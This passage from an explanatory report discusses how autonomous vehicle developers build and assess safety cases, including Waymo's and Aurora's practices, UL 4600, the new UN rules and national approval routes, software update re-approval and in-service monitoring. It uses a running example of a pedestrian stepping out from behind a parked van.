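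The claims about the ODD, the rule and perception explain why the car should be safe, and the tests check whether it is. The perception claim allows only 2 misses per 100,000 because injuries can also have causes other than late detection. If it allowed all 5, a single injury from another cause could make the top claim false.

This case would fail if enough pedestrians ran instead of walking. Suppose that 1 in 100 of those who step out is running at 3 m/s, and that the car, at a speed chosen for walkers, injures 1 in 20 of the runners. The car would then cause 50 injuries per 100,000 encounters, ten times the limit, even though it stays inside its ODD, obeys its rule and detects everybody in time. If the simulated pedestrians all walk, the 60,000 clean encounters won't reveal the problem.

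Bloomfield and colleagues call such a doubt a defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, and a rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false. The doubt about runners starts as an undercutting defeater, because tests with walkers provide little evidence about runners. It becomes a rebutting defeater if road recordings then show that 1 in 100 people runs. The developer can lower the car's speed or exclude streets near schools from the ODD. To keep the same speed and hold injuries to runners at 2 per 100,000 encounters, the developer would have to show that no more than 1 in 2,500 people runs.

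### What UL 4600 requires

*Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600), published by the American organisation UL Standards & Engagement, is a standard for writing and judging safety cases. It requires a case to cover topics including risk analysis, the design process, testing, data integrity, software tools and interaction with people other than drivers. It also contains long lists of prompts, which design teams should extend for their own vehicle. The standard's scope, as quoted in a catalogue entry, describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

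UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. A test standard for a van would specify the dummy, its distance from the bumper and the permitted speed at contact, and every competent laboratory should get the same result. Under UL 4600, the developer identifies a hazard, makes a claim about it and defends the claim with evidence. One car could therefore conform with a limit of 5 injuries per 100,000 encounters and another with a limit of 50, if each developer's argument satisfied its assessor.

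A fixed test covers only what it specifies, and a developer can tune a car to pass it. A safety case can cover hazards that no test standard mentions, but it depends on the judgment of whoever assesses the argument. Conformance to UL 4600 involves both self-assessment and independent assessment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

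### Structuring the argument for a whole vehicle

The van is one hazard among hundreds, and UL 4600 does not explain how to assemble them into one argument. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, derived ten structural requirements from earlier literature and from their own experience of writing and assessing such arguments. They work at the Technical University of Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the certification company TÜV SÜD. Their top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which they prefer to "the vehicle is safe" because the public may take "safe" to mean no risk at all. Below it they place four arguments:

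- The contextualisation argument explains the vehicle, its ODD and the terms used, so that an outsider can follow the rest.
- The process argument covers whether the organisation is capable of building a safe vehicle, including its safety culture, its work after release, and how it follows standards and laws.
- The product argument covers whether this vehicle's risk is low enough.
- The soundness argument covers what the authors did about doubts in their own reasoning, such as independent reviews and searches for defeaters.

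The product argument uses two kinds of acceptance criteria. Global criteria apply to the vehicle's total performance, such as one injury crash per million miles. Scenario-based criteria apply to particular situations, such as 5 injuries per 100,000 encounters at parked vans. For both, the developer must justify the criterion and show that the vehicle meets it and will keep meeting it in service. For scenario-based criteria, the developer must also argue that unforeseen situations will not violate any criterion.

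Using both global and scenario criteria is useful because a car can meet the global criterion while shifting risk onto pedestrians, and can meet every scenario criterion when the list omits some scenarios. Loba and colleagues leave open how to connect the two. One way is the earlier calculation for the van, which gave parked vehicles a 5% share of all injury crashes, but somebody still has to justify the 5%. Loba and colleagues built a full diagram for a project on automated trucks, and describe its main principles without publishing the diagram.

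The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues cover particular parts in more detail: safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that relies on machine learning, and later changes to the system. Bloomfield and colleagues intend them to support engineers' own thinking, not to be filled in like forms, and ran two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project, which set a minimum for what the safety case for any autonomous vehicle should cover: what the system is and where it will operate, how much trust it needs, whether it deserves enough trust for a first deployment, and whether it will still deserve it after the surroundings, the threats or the system's own condition change.

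### How Waymo decides on a release

A safety case supports a developer's decision about whether to release a vehicle. Waymo has published more about how it makes this decision than most developers have. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, described the method when the company's cars had driven more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver. With so few driverless miles, Waymo had to predict its crash rate. Engineers used simulation to replay drives that had a trained operator, and compared the predicted collisions with a human benchmark at each level of severity.

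They also assessed whether the car completed its trips and obeyed the rules of the road. They considered an ordinary driving test too low a standard because it covers only basic skills in normal driving. Before each launch, they set criteria, expressed as rates, for separate areas of performance. The final assessment combined the results with expert judgement, and a Safety Board of senior executives handled the most important safety issues. New operations started small and grew only if the cars performed as expected.

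Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out the later version's twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies them before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves to new areas or introduces new vehicles.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
| --- | --- |
| System safety | whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
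| Cybersecurity | how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement, and the risk from any it fails |
| Collision avoidance testing | results in conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
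| Impeded progress | rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | scores in scenario tests, and how often the car breaks selected rules |
| Vulnerable road users | all notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | performance in situations that could injure somebody badly, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | the worst plausible result of each reported software bug |
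| Risk management | whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | monitoring of cars in service, and readiness to suspend them |

The pedestrian behind the van could affect results on several of these criteria: collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, vulnerable road users and high severity. Waymo overlaps them deliberately because it does not think any one method covers everything. The impeded-progress criterion covers a car that stops at every van. But the collision-avoidance criterion has passing scores for groups of scenarios, so good results elsewhere in a group could offset bad ones at parked vans, unless another criterion reveals the problem.

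The decision passes through three levels of staff:

1. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets before the evaluation begins. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the targets, and the Safety Board approves them.
2. When a release is ready for review, each owner writes a report on it and presents the results.
3. The steering committee considers all the reports together and drafts a recommendation.
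4. The Safety Board decides whether to release the software, and on what terms.

Waymo combines the twelve results qualitatively because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up such different kinds of risk into one number. No criterion takes precedence over the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. Koopman, by contrast, proposes that a car must meet every threshold. Waymo's approach lets experts discount a misleading indicator, but it also lets managers who are impatient to launch discount a valid one.

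The board can also approve a release with limits. It may leave dense fog out of the ODD, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's mileage or divide the miles unevenly between cities. Suppose the evidence on parked vans shows only that the injury rate is below 13 per 100 million miles, as 23 million miles without such an injury would. With a cap of one million miles, the expected number of such injuries is at most 0.13. The cap limits how many people a wrong decision can hurt before anyone notices, but it doesn't reduce a pedestrian's risk in each encounter.

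Favarò and colleagues publish no targets, arguing that the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure, so an outsider can't tell whether a car that injured 50 pedestrians per 100,000 encounters would have passed. Waymo's low injury rate on the road is encouraging, but a good car would have a low rate even under a poor approval process. A more direct test of the process would be to compare the collision rate predicted for each release with the rate that followed, a comparison Waymo monitors internally.

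### Aurora's case and practice at other companies

Aurora has published an outline of its safety case, whose top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support this one, namely that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and that the company is trustworthy. Aurora selects the claims that apply to each use. When a human operator is in the cab, the case includes claims about how the company hires and trains operators. The case for driverless vehicles replaces these with claims about operating without a human operator.

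Aurora reported in 2025 that it was close to finishing, or "closing", the driverless safety case for its route between Dallas and Houston. It then began regular driverless deliveries on the route, and FleetOwner reported more than 1,200 miles without a driver at the launch. That distance is far too short to establish a crash rate, so the decision to launch must have rested almost entirely on the safety case and the earlier testing behind it.

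Aurora's outline shows more of the argument than Waymo's criteria do, but less of how anyone decides that the evidence is good enough. One of its claims is that "safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety". This could be true even if every indicator were getting worse.

Other companies also seem to combine numbers and judgement when deciding on release. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners, each from a different company, in six countries. Some used measures of performance and test coverage, and one described staged releases with mileage targets. Two relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough, and two said time and resources limited how much they could test. One, who built arguments in goal structuring notation, still found it hard to say what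 "safe enough" meant in the top-level goal, which UL 4600 also leaves undefined. With only nine participants, most of them contacts of the researchers, the interviews can't show how common each practice is.

### Where safety cases go wrong

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence, and a tidy tree of claims can make the case look more complete than it is. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) accept that this may apply to Waymo's own case, which uses tables in ordinary language instead of diagrams. They added a column for the limitations of each piece of evidence and another for counter-arguments, where they must state the alternatives and why they rejected them. For the van, the counter-argument column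 might read: "Use running speed everywhere. Rejected because no speed is safe with a gap of 1.5 m."

Waymo also has the case written by a team that did not develop or carry out the methods it describes, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This separation should help, since people are often reluctant to criticize their own work. But all these people still work for Waymo, and a column for doubts contains only those that somebody chose to write down. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a stronger exercise, in which people build a counter-case to try to refute the claim.

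A related fault is to fit the claim to the evidence. A developer might aim to show a limit of 5 injuries per 100,000 encounters but have only 20,000 injury-free simulations, which support a limit of 15. It can run another 40,000 simulations to support the original limit, or it can change the claim to 15, and the finished document will look equally sound either way. Setting targets before each evaluation, as Waymo does, prevents the easiest form of this, but an outsider could confirm that the targets came first only if the developer published them, or lodged them with an independent party, before the tests.

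There is no accepted way to calculate how much confidence a whole safety case deserves. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four claims about the van. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all four claims are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the doubts are related, the chance could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. That range is tolerable, but a full case may have 100 claims. If the assessor is 99% sure of each, the chance that all are true is about 37% if the doubts are independent, and anywhere from 0 to 99% if they are not. These figures also don't account for the possibility that the case is missing a necessary claim.

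Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as a research topic, and expect that in many cases people will instead judge whether any significant doubts remain. Loba and colleagues mention one proposal for calculating it with subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps uncertainty separate from disbelief. This would make the arithmetic consistent, but somebody would still have to supply the initial judgements.

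Outside assessment is the usual remedy for bias, though the maker generally chooses and pays the assessor. Its value also depends on what the assessor examines:

| Developer | Assessor | What the assessor examined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | TÜV SÜD | how the company creates and manages its safety case |
| Aurora | Edge Case | the structure of the case and the claims |
| Torc | an outside company | the framework, the arguments and the quality of the evidence for each claim |

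Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD read its policies, interviewed staff and found that the programme followed an industry best practice and an international standard. That is evidence of an orderly process, but a company with one can still reach the wrong conclusion about its cars. According to Business Wire, Aurora retained Edge Case in early 2026 to measure its safety case against UL 4600 and other guidance, including some from AVSC, the industry consortium. Edge Case had helped to develop UL 4600, and Aurora had contributed to an AVSC best practice on safety cases. The maker, the assessor and the people who wrote the guidance are therefore less separate than the word "independent" suggests. This does not imply a biased result, because the field is small and the people who know most about safety cases often wrote the rules. As described, Torc's review would be the deepest of the three, because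 it extends to the evidence.

Assessors also lack an agreed method for evaluating safety cases. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) describes systematic methods as underdeveloped and proposes a three-stage procedure, which includes comparing the argument with safety cases that others have already reviewed and a structured check on the quality of the evidence. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed reported no generally effective solution for acceptance criteria or for arguing the safety of systems that learn.

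Secrecy makes all these faults harder to find. Waymo has published its method but not its safety case, and Aurora has published its claims without the evidence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW developed and released its first Level 3 system, but notes that its example numbers sacrifice realism for clarity. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect designs and security details, but a robotaxi maker could publish its limit for parked vans, the number of encounters it tested and the number of injuries without telling competitors much about how the car works.

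Some evidence suggests that openness helps. Outsiders can find the weaknesses in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, because its team published the whole safety argument. If a developer will not publish its safety case, a regulator with the legal power to demand it could at least read it in confidence.

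## Getting approval from regulators

New UN rules will let approval authorities examine a manufacturer's safety case before its cars go on sale. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two texts with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how they differ. UN Regulation 185 is for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. It binds the countries that apply it, and they accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

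Both texts cover systems at Level 3 and above. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they make sense for vehicles without a driver's controls, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

### Legal status in December 2026

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives governments six months to object. If more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by the end of January 2027, the regulation fails. Otherwise it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. It will not bind countries that have objected or have announced that they will not apply it from that date.

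GTR 26 has no such waiting period. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the forum's vote establishes a global technical regulation. Each signatory should then start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and must give the forum written reasons if it finds it can't.

GRVA, the working party that prepared both texts, submitted a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 to the forum's session of 16–20 November. GlobalAutoRegs lists the document's contents, which range from definitions to the structure of the safety case and include the advice on competent drivers described earlier. The May draft was meant to explain the requirements without adding obligations, so a manufacturer may depart from the guidance but will probably have to tell the authority why. GRVA has also set up workshops where authorities and companies can compare how they apply the rules, and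 the first took place on 15 October.

### From the audit to in-service reporting

The rules give the manufacturer five main things to get through. For a car that will pass parked vans, they might go like this:

1. The authority audits the safety management system, which has to cover development, production and use. An auditor might pick one near miss with a pedestrian and check whether the report reached the engineers who set the car's speed past parked vehicles.
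2. The authority assesses whether the manufacturer's simulations, track tests and road tests are credible. The manufacturer might show that simulated and real stopping distances agree on wet and dry roads.
3. The manufacturer submits its safety case, and the authority reviews it.
4. The authority may run confirmatory tests of its own, for instance by releasing a dummy from behind a van at a distance it has not announced.
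5. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its cars and reports safety-relevant events.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The applicant therefore writes most of the criteria, and the authority decides whether they are good enough.

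The January draft left several of these steps loosely defined. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, complained that the draft didn't clearly specify the auditors' qualifications or how often audits take place. The draft required an independent review of the safety case but didn't state whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. It also gave no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. Yet its simulation requirements were so detailed that manufacturers would have to document the qualifications of individual staff. The Alliance would rather have authorities check the simulator's results. For the van this seems right, because a well-qualified team can still model the tyres incorrectly.

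The Alliance also suggested that an audit of the manufacturer's testing could replace confirmatory tests, which the draft made optional for each country. This would be a mistake, because confirmatory tests are the authority's main chance to see the car itself before approval. A few dozen runs can't establish that the injury rate is low, but they can show that the real car needs more room to stop than the simulated one. That matters because much of the safety case may depend on the simulator.

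After the vote, Britain raised a more basic problem in a paper of 30 September, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment provision, Britain pointed out, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. If a requirement has no method of assessment, one authority may check it thoroughly and another may overlook it. Britain asked whether to align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it.

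### Making two of the requirements testable

Sidley quotes from the draft GTR that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Another requirement is that the ADS "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to its driving. Neither has a number. To make them testable at the parked van, an applicant could add the following, using the illustrative figures from earlier:

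| What the applicant adds | Not causing a collision | Detecting and responding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | a parked vehicle up to 40 m ahead hides an area large enough for a person | a pedestrian comes into view from behind a parked vehicle |
| Quantity | speed past the hidden area, and injuries per encounter | time until the detector reports the pedestrian |
| Threshold | speed at most 2a(c/w − t), and at most 5 injuries per 100,000 encounters | longer than half a second in at most 2 of 100,000 approaches |
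| Method | 1,000 recorded passes and 60,000 simulated encounters | 150,000 recorded approaches without such a miss |

The applicant also has to define "cause". Suppose the car passes the van at 22 mph with a gap of 2 m and hits a child who runs out at 3 m/s. If the applicant's formula assumes that people walk at 1.5 m/s, the car was within its limit, and the applicant can argue that the child's running caused the collision. If the formula assumes running speed, the limit was about 4 mph and the car caused the collision. The authority should therefore make the applicant commit to an assumed pedestrian speed before the tests.

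SAE International, the engineering society behind the automation levels, proposed a procedure for such cases in May 2026. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the ADS during its real-world tests or the confirmatory tests. If the ADS played a part, the manufacturer would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the factors responsible. This would stop a manufacturer from dismissing a collision as bad luck, but the analyst would still need to know how the car should have behaved.

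The Alliance objects that no driving system can promise never to cause a collision, because some road users are hidden from view and vehicles can't stop instantly. It would prefer a requirement that systems be free of unreasonable risk. The Alliance is right that no amount of testing could prove a system will never cause a collision. But "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold either, and under the absolute wording a manufacturer can't use a good fleet average to excuse a particular crash.

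The detection requirement also has a gap, because a hidden area behind a van is not obviously an object or an event. An applicant could therefore claim to comply by detecting only pedestrians who are already visible. The safety case should list the edge of the hidden area as something the car must detect. Otherwise it repeats the omission that Nolte and colleagues found in their specification, and the authority has to notice what is missing.

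### The European, British, Chinese and American routes

National and regional rules divide the work between numbers and argument differently.

| Route | Fixed in numbers or specific behaviour | Left to argument | Who judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 185 | some details of data recording, hardly anything about driving | whether the car drives at least as well as a competent and careful human | the authority that grants the approval |
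| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | performance tests, and an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours | whether risk is reasonable in all relevant scenarios | a national approval authority |
| Britain | technical requirements at type approval, but no casualty target in the draft safety principles | whether the car drives as safely as a careful and competent human | the vehicle approval agency, then the transport secretary |
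| China, GB 44721-2026 | what the car must do when it can't continue, such as stopping at the roadside | for example, whether a failure was severe enough to justify stopping in the lane | the authorities that approve vehicle types |
| United States | ordinary vehicle standards, with none for automated driving as such | after sale, whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk | the manufacturer, then NHTSA |

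**The European Union** already has a regulation for Level 4 vehicles, most recently amended in March 2026. The 2022 text gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for the whole system, and lets manufacturers justify a different one. At an average of 25 mph, this is one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million miles. At 60 mph, it is 0.17 per 100 million miles. The rate on American roads is about 1.1.

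Manufacturers would still have to rely mostly on argument to show that they met this number. By the zero-failure bound, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met the criterion, which would take a thousand cars driving day and night nearly three and a half years. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval system soon after the vote. That would give applicants a more detailed process but would not make a death rate easier to prove.

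In Britain, manufacturers will need both type approval and authorisation. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements for type approval. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds authorisation, licences for operators and regulation of vehicles in use, although the government still has to write much of the detailed legislation. Type approval and authorisation can apply different standards. For example, the approval agency could accept a car's speed past parked vans as technically sound, and the transport secretary could still find that it increases the risk to pedestrians disproportionately.

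**China** published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, the same day as the UN notice. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, and applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate told GRVA that the standard builds on the draft GTR but has additional and more detailed provisions.

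The extra detail in the Chinese provisions on stopping makes them easier to test. If the person in a Level 3 car doesn't take over when asked, the car must carry out a manoeuvre to minimise risk. It must be able to change lanes, switch on its hazard lights and aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The person must still be able to intervene, and can't reactivate the system until the powertrain has been restarted. A tester can check nearly all of this in an afternoon by disabling a sensor on a track, although deciding what counts as a "severe" failure needs more discussion.

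**The United States** leaves certification to the manufacturer. Federal safety standards must be objective, so that a company can test its own car and know whether it complies. No federal standard for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The Alliance quotes NHTSA acknowledging that the data, methods and metrics needed for such a standard did not yet exist. A company whose driverless car meets the ordinary standards can therefore launch it without showing a federal regulator its safety case, although states have their own rules. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall after the launch.

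GTR 26 will not change this automatically, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write it into US law. Much of it could hardly become a federal safety standard anyway, because "competent and careful" is not an objective test, and the duty to obey traffic rules depends on state and local laws that often call for judgement. The Alliance suggests putting the safety case into a different type of federal regulation that covers documents and reporting. NHTSA could then audit a safety case without having to approve it before launch.

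NHTSA has so far chosen voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket (a public file for comments) on updating its guidance for automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, comments are open until 31 July 2027 and NHTSA may extend the deadline. NHTSA has listed 15 possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management systems, behavioural competencies, remote assistance and work zones. It plans to release drafts chapter by chapter and combine them at the end, so the complete guidance is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

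Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. It does not appear to have become law by early December.

### Outcome-based rules or fixed tests

Supporters of the UN approach argue that rules about outcomes can keep up with technology that changes faster than regulators can write tests. Siddartha Khastgir, who wrote the British specification for operational design domains, welcomed the rules as technology-neutral in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The same requirement can apply to a car with lidar, a car with only cameras and an end-to-end system, although Japan has asked whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

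Results from a fixed test are easier to compare across manufacturers, but manufacturers can design their cars to pass it. Suppose a standard requires the car to stop for a dummy that emerges from behind a van 15 m ahead. A car with the response time and braking assumed earlier can pass by driving past every van at 24 mph. If a real pedestrian appears 10 m ahead, the car hits them at about 17 mph. A competent assessor reading a safety case would ask what happens at 10 m, but a tester following the standard has no reason to.

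That advantage disappears if the assessor isn't competent. The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft GTR expects. It has an interest in saying this, since its members would bear the cost of such assessments, but the claim is plausible. An assessor has to understand simulation, statistics, learned software and human behaviour, and the companies being assessed compete to hire people with those skills.

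Mutual recognition makes the weakest assessor more important. Suppose one authority accepts the assumption that people step out from behind a van at 1.5 m/s, which allows a car to pass the van at 22 mph with a 2 m gap. Another authority would have insisted on 1.8 m/s, which allows only 16 mph. The manufacturer can apply to the first authority and sell the car in both countries. In January, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also apply to countries that receive an approval, and Britain replied that they apply only to countries that grant approvals. A receiving country may therefore have nobody who can judge whether the approval was sound.

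Industry's reaction was mixed. The international carmakers' association OICA welcomed the texts, and the Alliance supported ratifying GTR 26 despite its many objections. Besides vagueness, the Alliance worries about delay, because the draft set no deadline for an authority's decision and provided no way to appeal. It also fears that competitors could learn trade secrets through assessors, and that lawyers could obtain safety cases and use a company's own doubts against it in court. This last concern deserves more attention, since engineers who expect a jury to read their counter-arguments may write fewer of them. By contrast, *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, called the requirements for driving skill modest.

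The Alliance complains that the rules are both too vague and too prescriptive. Both complaints can be right if the rules are vague about the car but prescriptive about the company. An authority that set a few limits on the car's behaviour could be less strict about the manufacturer's paperwork.

Safety groups have concentrated on what happens when a Level 3 car hands control back to a human. The European Transport Safety Council, with Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, proposed amendments on this in September and October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the automated driving system would keep the car under safe control until the handover was complete, reduce its own control gradually, and take over again if the person wasn't driving safely. Films and other distractions that the car provides only while driving itself would stop as soon as the handover began. If the person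 was still not "suitably engaged" when time ran out, the car would bring itself to a safer state instead of handing over.

They also tried to define "suitably engaged" as being physically able to reach the controls, looking at areas relevant to driving, and having responded appropriately to the handover. A camera can check most of this, but somebody has to decide how long a glance must last. The Alliance raised a similar problem with "awake" and "correctly seated", so industry and safety groups agree that at least some of these terms need definitions.

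A sensible compromise would keep the safety case and add a small number of common track tests so that authorities could compare cars. The exact test values would be kept secret, as suggested earlier. GRVA has set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, which will first meet on 17 December 2026. If it produces a shared pool of scenarios, authorities with little experience could use those written by others. They could also use the pool to identify cars that another authority has approved but that fail many of the scenarios.

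### Re-approving software updates

An approval covers a particular version of the car, but the software may change every few weeks. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to have an audited process for managing them. For each update, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer works out whether the update could affect anything that an approval covers.
2. If it couldn't, the manufacturer records its reasons and releases the update.
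3. If it could, the manufacturer goes to the approval authority, which may extend the existing approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval.
4. The manufacturer changes the software's identification number where the approval has changed, so that an inspector can check which version a car is running.

Learned components make the first step difficult, because retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, any retrained model counts as a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again and have reassessed before a controlled release. The paper also rules out learning in the field, so a car can't gradually change its own behaviour between approvals. Treating every retrained model as a new version is safe, but it makes updates slow if each one needs a full review.

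Suppose a company finishes a new software version every six weeks and the authority takes three months to review each one. Two newer versions will be ready before the first is approved. At the rate assumed earlier, a fleet driving 50 million miles in those three months would have 50,000 encounters with pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles. The delay leads to about one more injury if the update would have reduced injuries from 5 to 2.5 per 100,000 encounters, but prevents seven or eight if the update would have raised them to 20. Review is worth the delay if bad updates are common enough, but nobody outside the companies knows how common they are.

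According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system in October 2026. It would add audited processes for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, so that authorities wouldn't need to re-approve each model update. This would suit small, frequent changes, but auditing the processes alone seems insufficient because no authority would check the new model itself. The authority could approve a set of tests and limits in advance, such as no more than 2 late detections in 100,000 approaches, and allow the immediate release of any version that passed. A version that changed the sensors, the operational design domain or the limits would still need a full review.

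In the United States the manufacturer makes this decision itself. NHTSA doesn't approve updates before release, so a company can correct a dangerous fault within days, but it can also introduce one just as quickly.

### Approving a system in parts

Some companies make only the driving system and sell it to several carmakers. Britain's government and its vehicle approval agency suggested in October 2026 that authorities might approve an ADS as a "separate technical unit", as they already do with some other vehicle parts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would allow independent audits and avoid repeating the assessment for each new vehicle type. However, the requirements are difficult to split, suppliers may withhold information, and legal responsibility is unclear.

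The van shows how hard it can be to split approval between the supplier and the carmaker. With a 2 m gap and people walking at 1.5 m/s, the formula allows 22 mph in a car that brakes at 6 m/s², but only 19 mph in a delivery van that brakes at 5 m/s². The supplier's approval would have to cover the formula, and the carmaker's would have to establish the braking figure. Both could be correct, and the vehicle could still drive too fast because someone had entered the wrong braking figure. The British paper therefore suggests also validating the system in actual vehicles.

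*Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi, Rozier and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the system into three layers by type of decision. The lowest layer handles reactions, such as control of the brakes. The middle layer follows explicit rules, and the top layer applies principles when the rules conflict or give no answer. The proposal covers autonomous systems in general, including aircraft and robots.

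| Layer | Example on the street with the van | Suitable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactions | brake at 6 m/s² within half a second | track tests |
| Rules | keep to the speed limit for hidden areas | formal proof, and checks of recorded drives |
| Principles | decide whether to cross a solid white line to get round a broken-down lorry | a published ranking of rules, and review of difficult cases |

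Regulators can assess each layer with the kind of evidence that suits it. Tests are enough for the brakes, for example, but deciding when a car may cross a white line takes philosophical argument. Regulators could also begin with the lower layers, where they have the most experience, and restrict the car to situations that rarely involve the top layer.

The layers still depend on one another and on perception, so an authority would have to test the whole car as well. An end-to-end system may have no separate rule layer to certify. Its maker would have to add one, such as a checker that can reject any path that passes the van too fast, or show through the car's behaviour alone that it follows the rule.

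## Monitoring cars in service and correcting the requirements

Manufacturers write most of a car's requirements before it has encountered most of the situations it will face, so some requirements will be wrong and others will be missing. UN Regulation 185 requires manufacturers to monitor their cars after approval, but monitoring helps only if someone works out whether each event calls for a change to the requirements and makes any change needed.

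### From an event on the road to a new requirement

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard and stops half a metre from a child who has run out from behind a parked van. A thorough response would go like this:

1. The car's software or the operator's staff flag the event and save the sensor data.
2. The operator reports it to the regulator if the law requires a report.
3. Engineers replay the recording to find out what the car detected, when it did so, and why it had chosen its speed.
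4. They decide whether the software broke a requirement or whether the requirement itself was wrong or missing.
5. They correct the software, the requirement or both.
6. They add the event to the test collection, with variations such as a faster child, a lorry and a wet road.
7. The operator releases the new software to a few cars and then to the rest.
8. Staff check that such events have become rarer and that nothing else has got worse.

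The fourth step determines the repair, and similar near misses can lead to quite different answers:

| What the recording shows | Diagnosis | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car passed at 27 mph, though its rule allowed only 22 | the software broke the requirement | correct the software |
| The car passed at 22 mph, as allowed, but the child was running at 3 m/s | the requirement assumes that people walk | assume a higher speed in such places |
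| The child came out of a queue of stopped cars, and the rule covers only parked vehicles | the requirement is missing | extend the rule to anything that hides a person |
| The rain was too heavy for the ODD, but the car kept driving | the car did not notice that it had left its ODD | measure rain better |

An engineer who skipped this step might retrain the pedestrian detector, which could have worked perfectly in all four cases.

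Correcting a requirement can make the cars much slower. In the Santa Monica case, NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools, especially when children are arriving or leaving. Allowing for running children there would cut the maximum speed for passing a parked vehicle with a 2 m gap from 22 mph to 4 mph. A developer might reasonably choose a speed in between.

### Safety performance indicators

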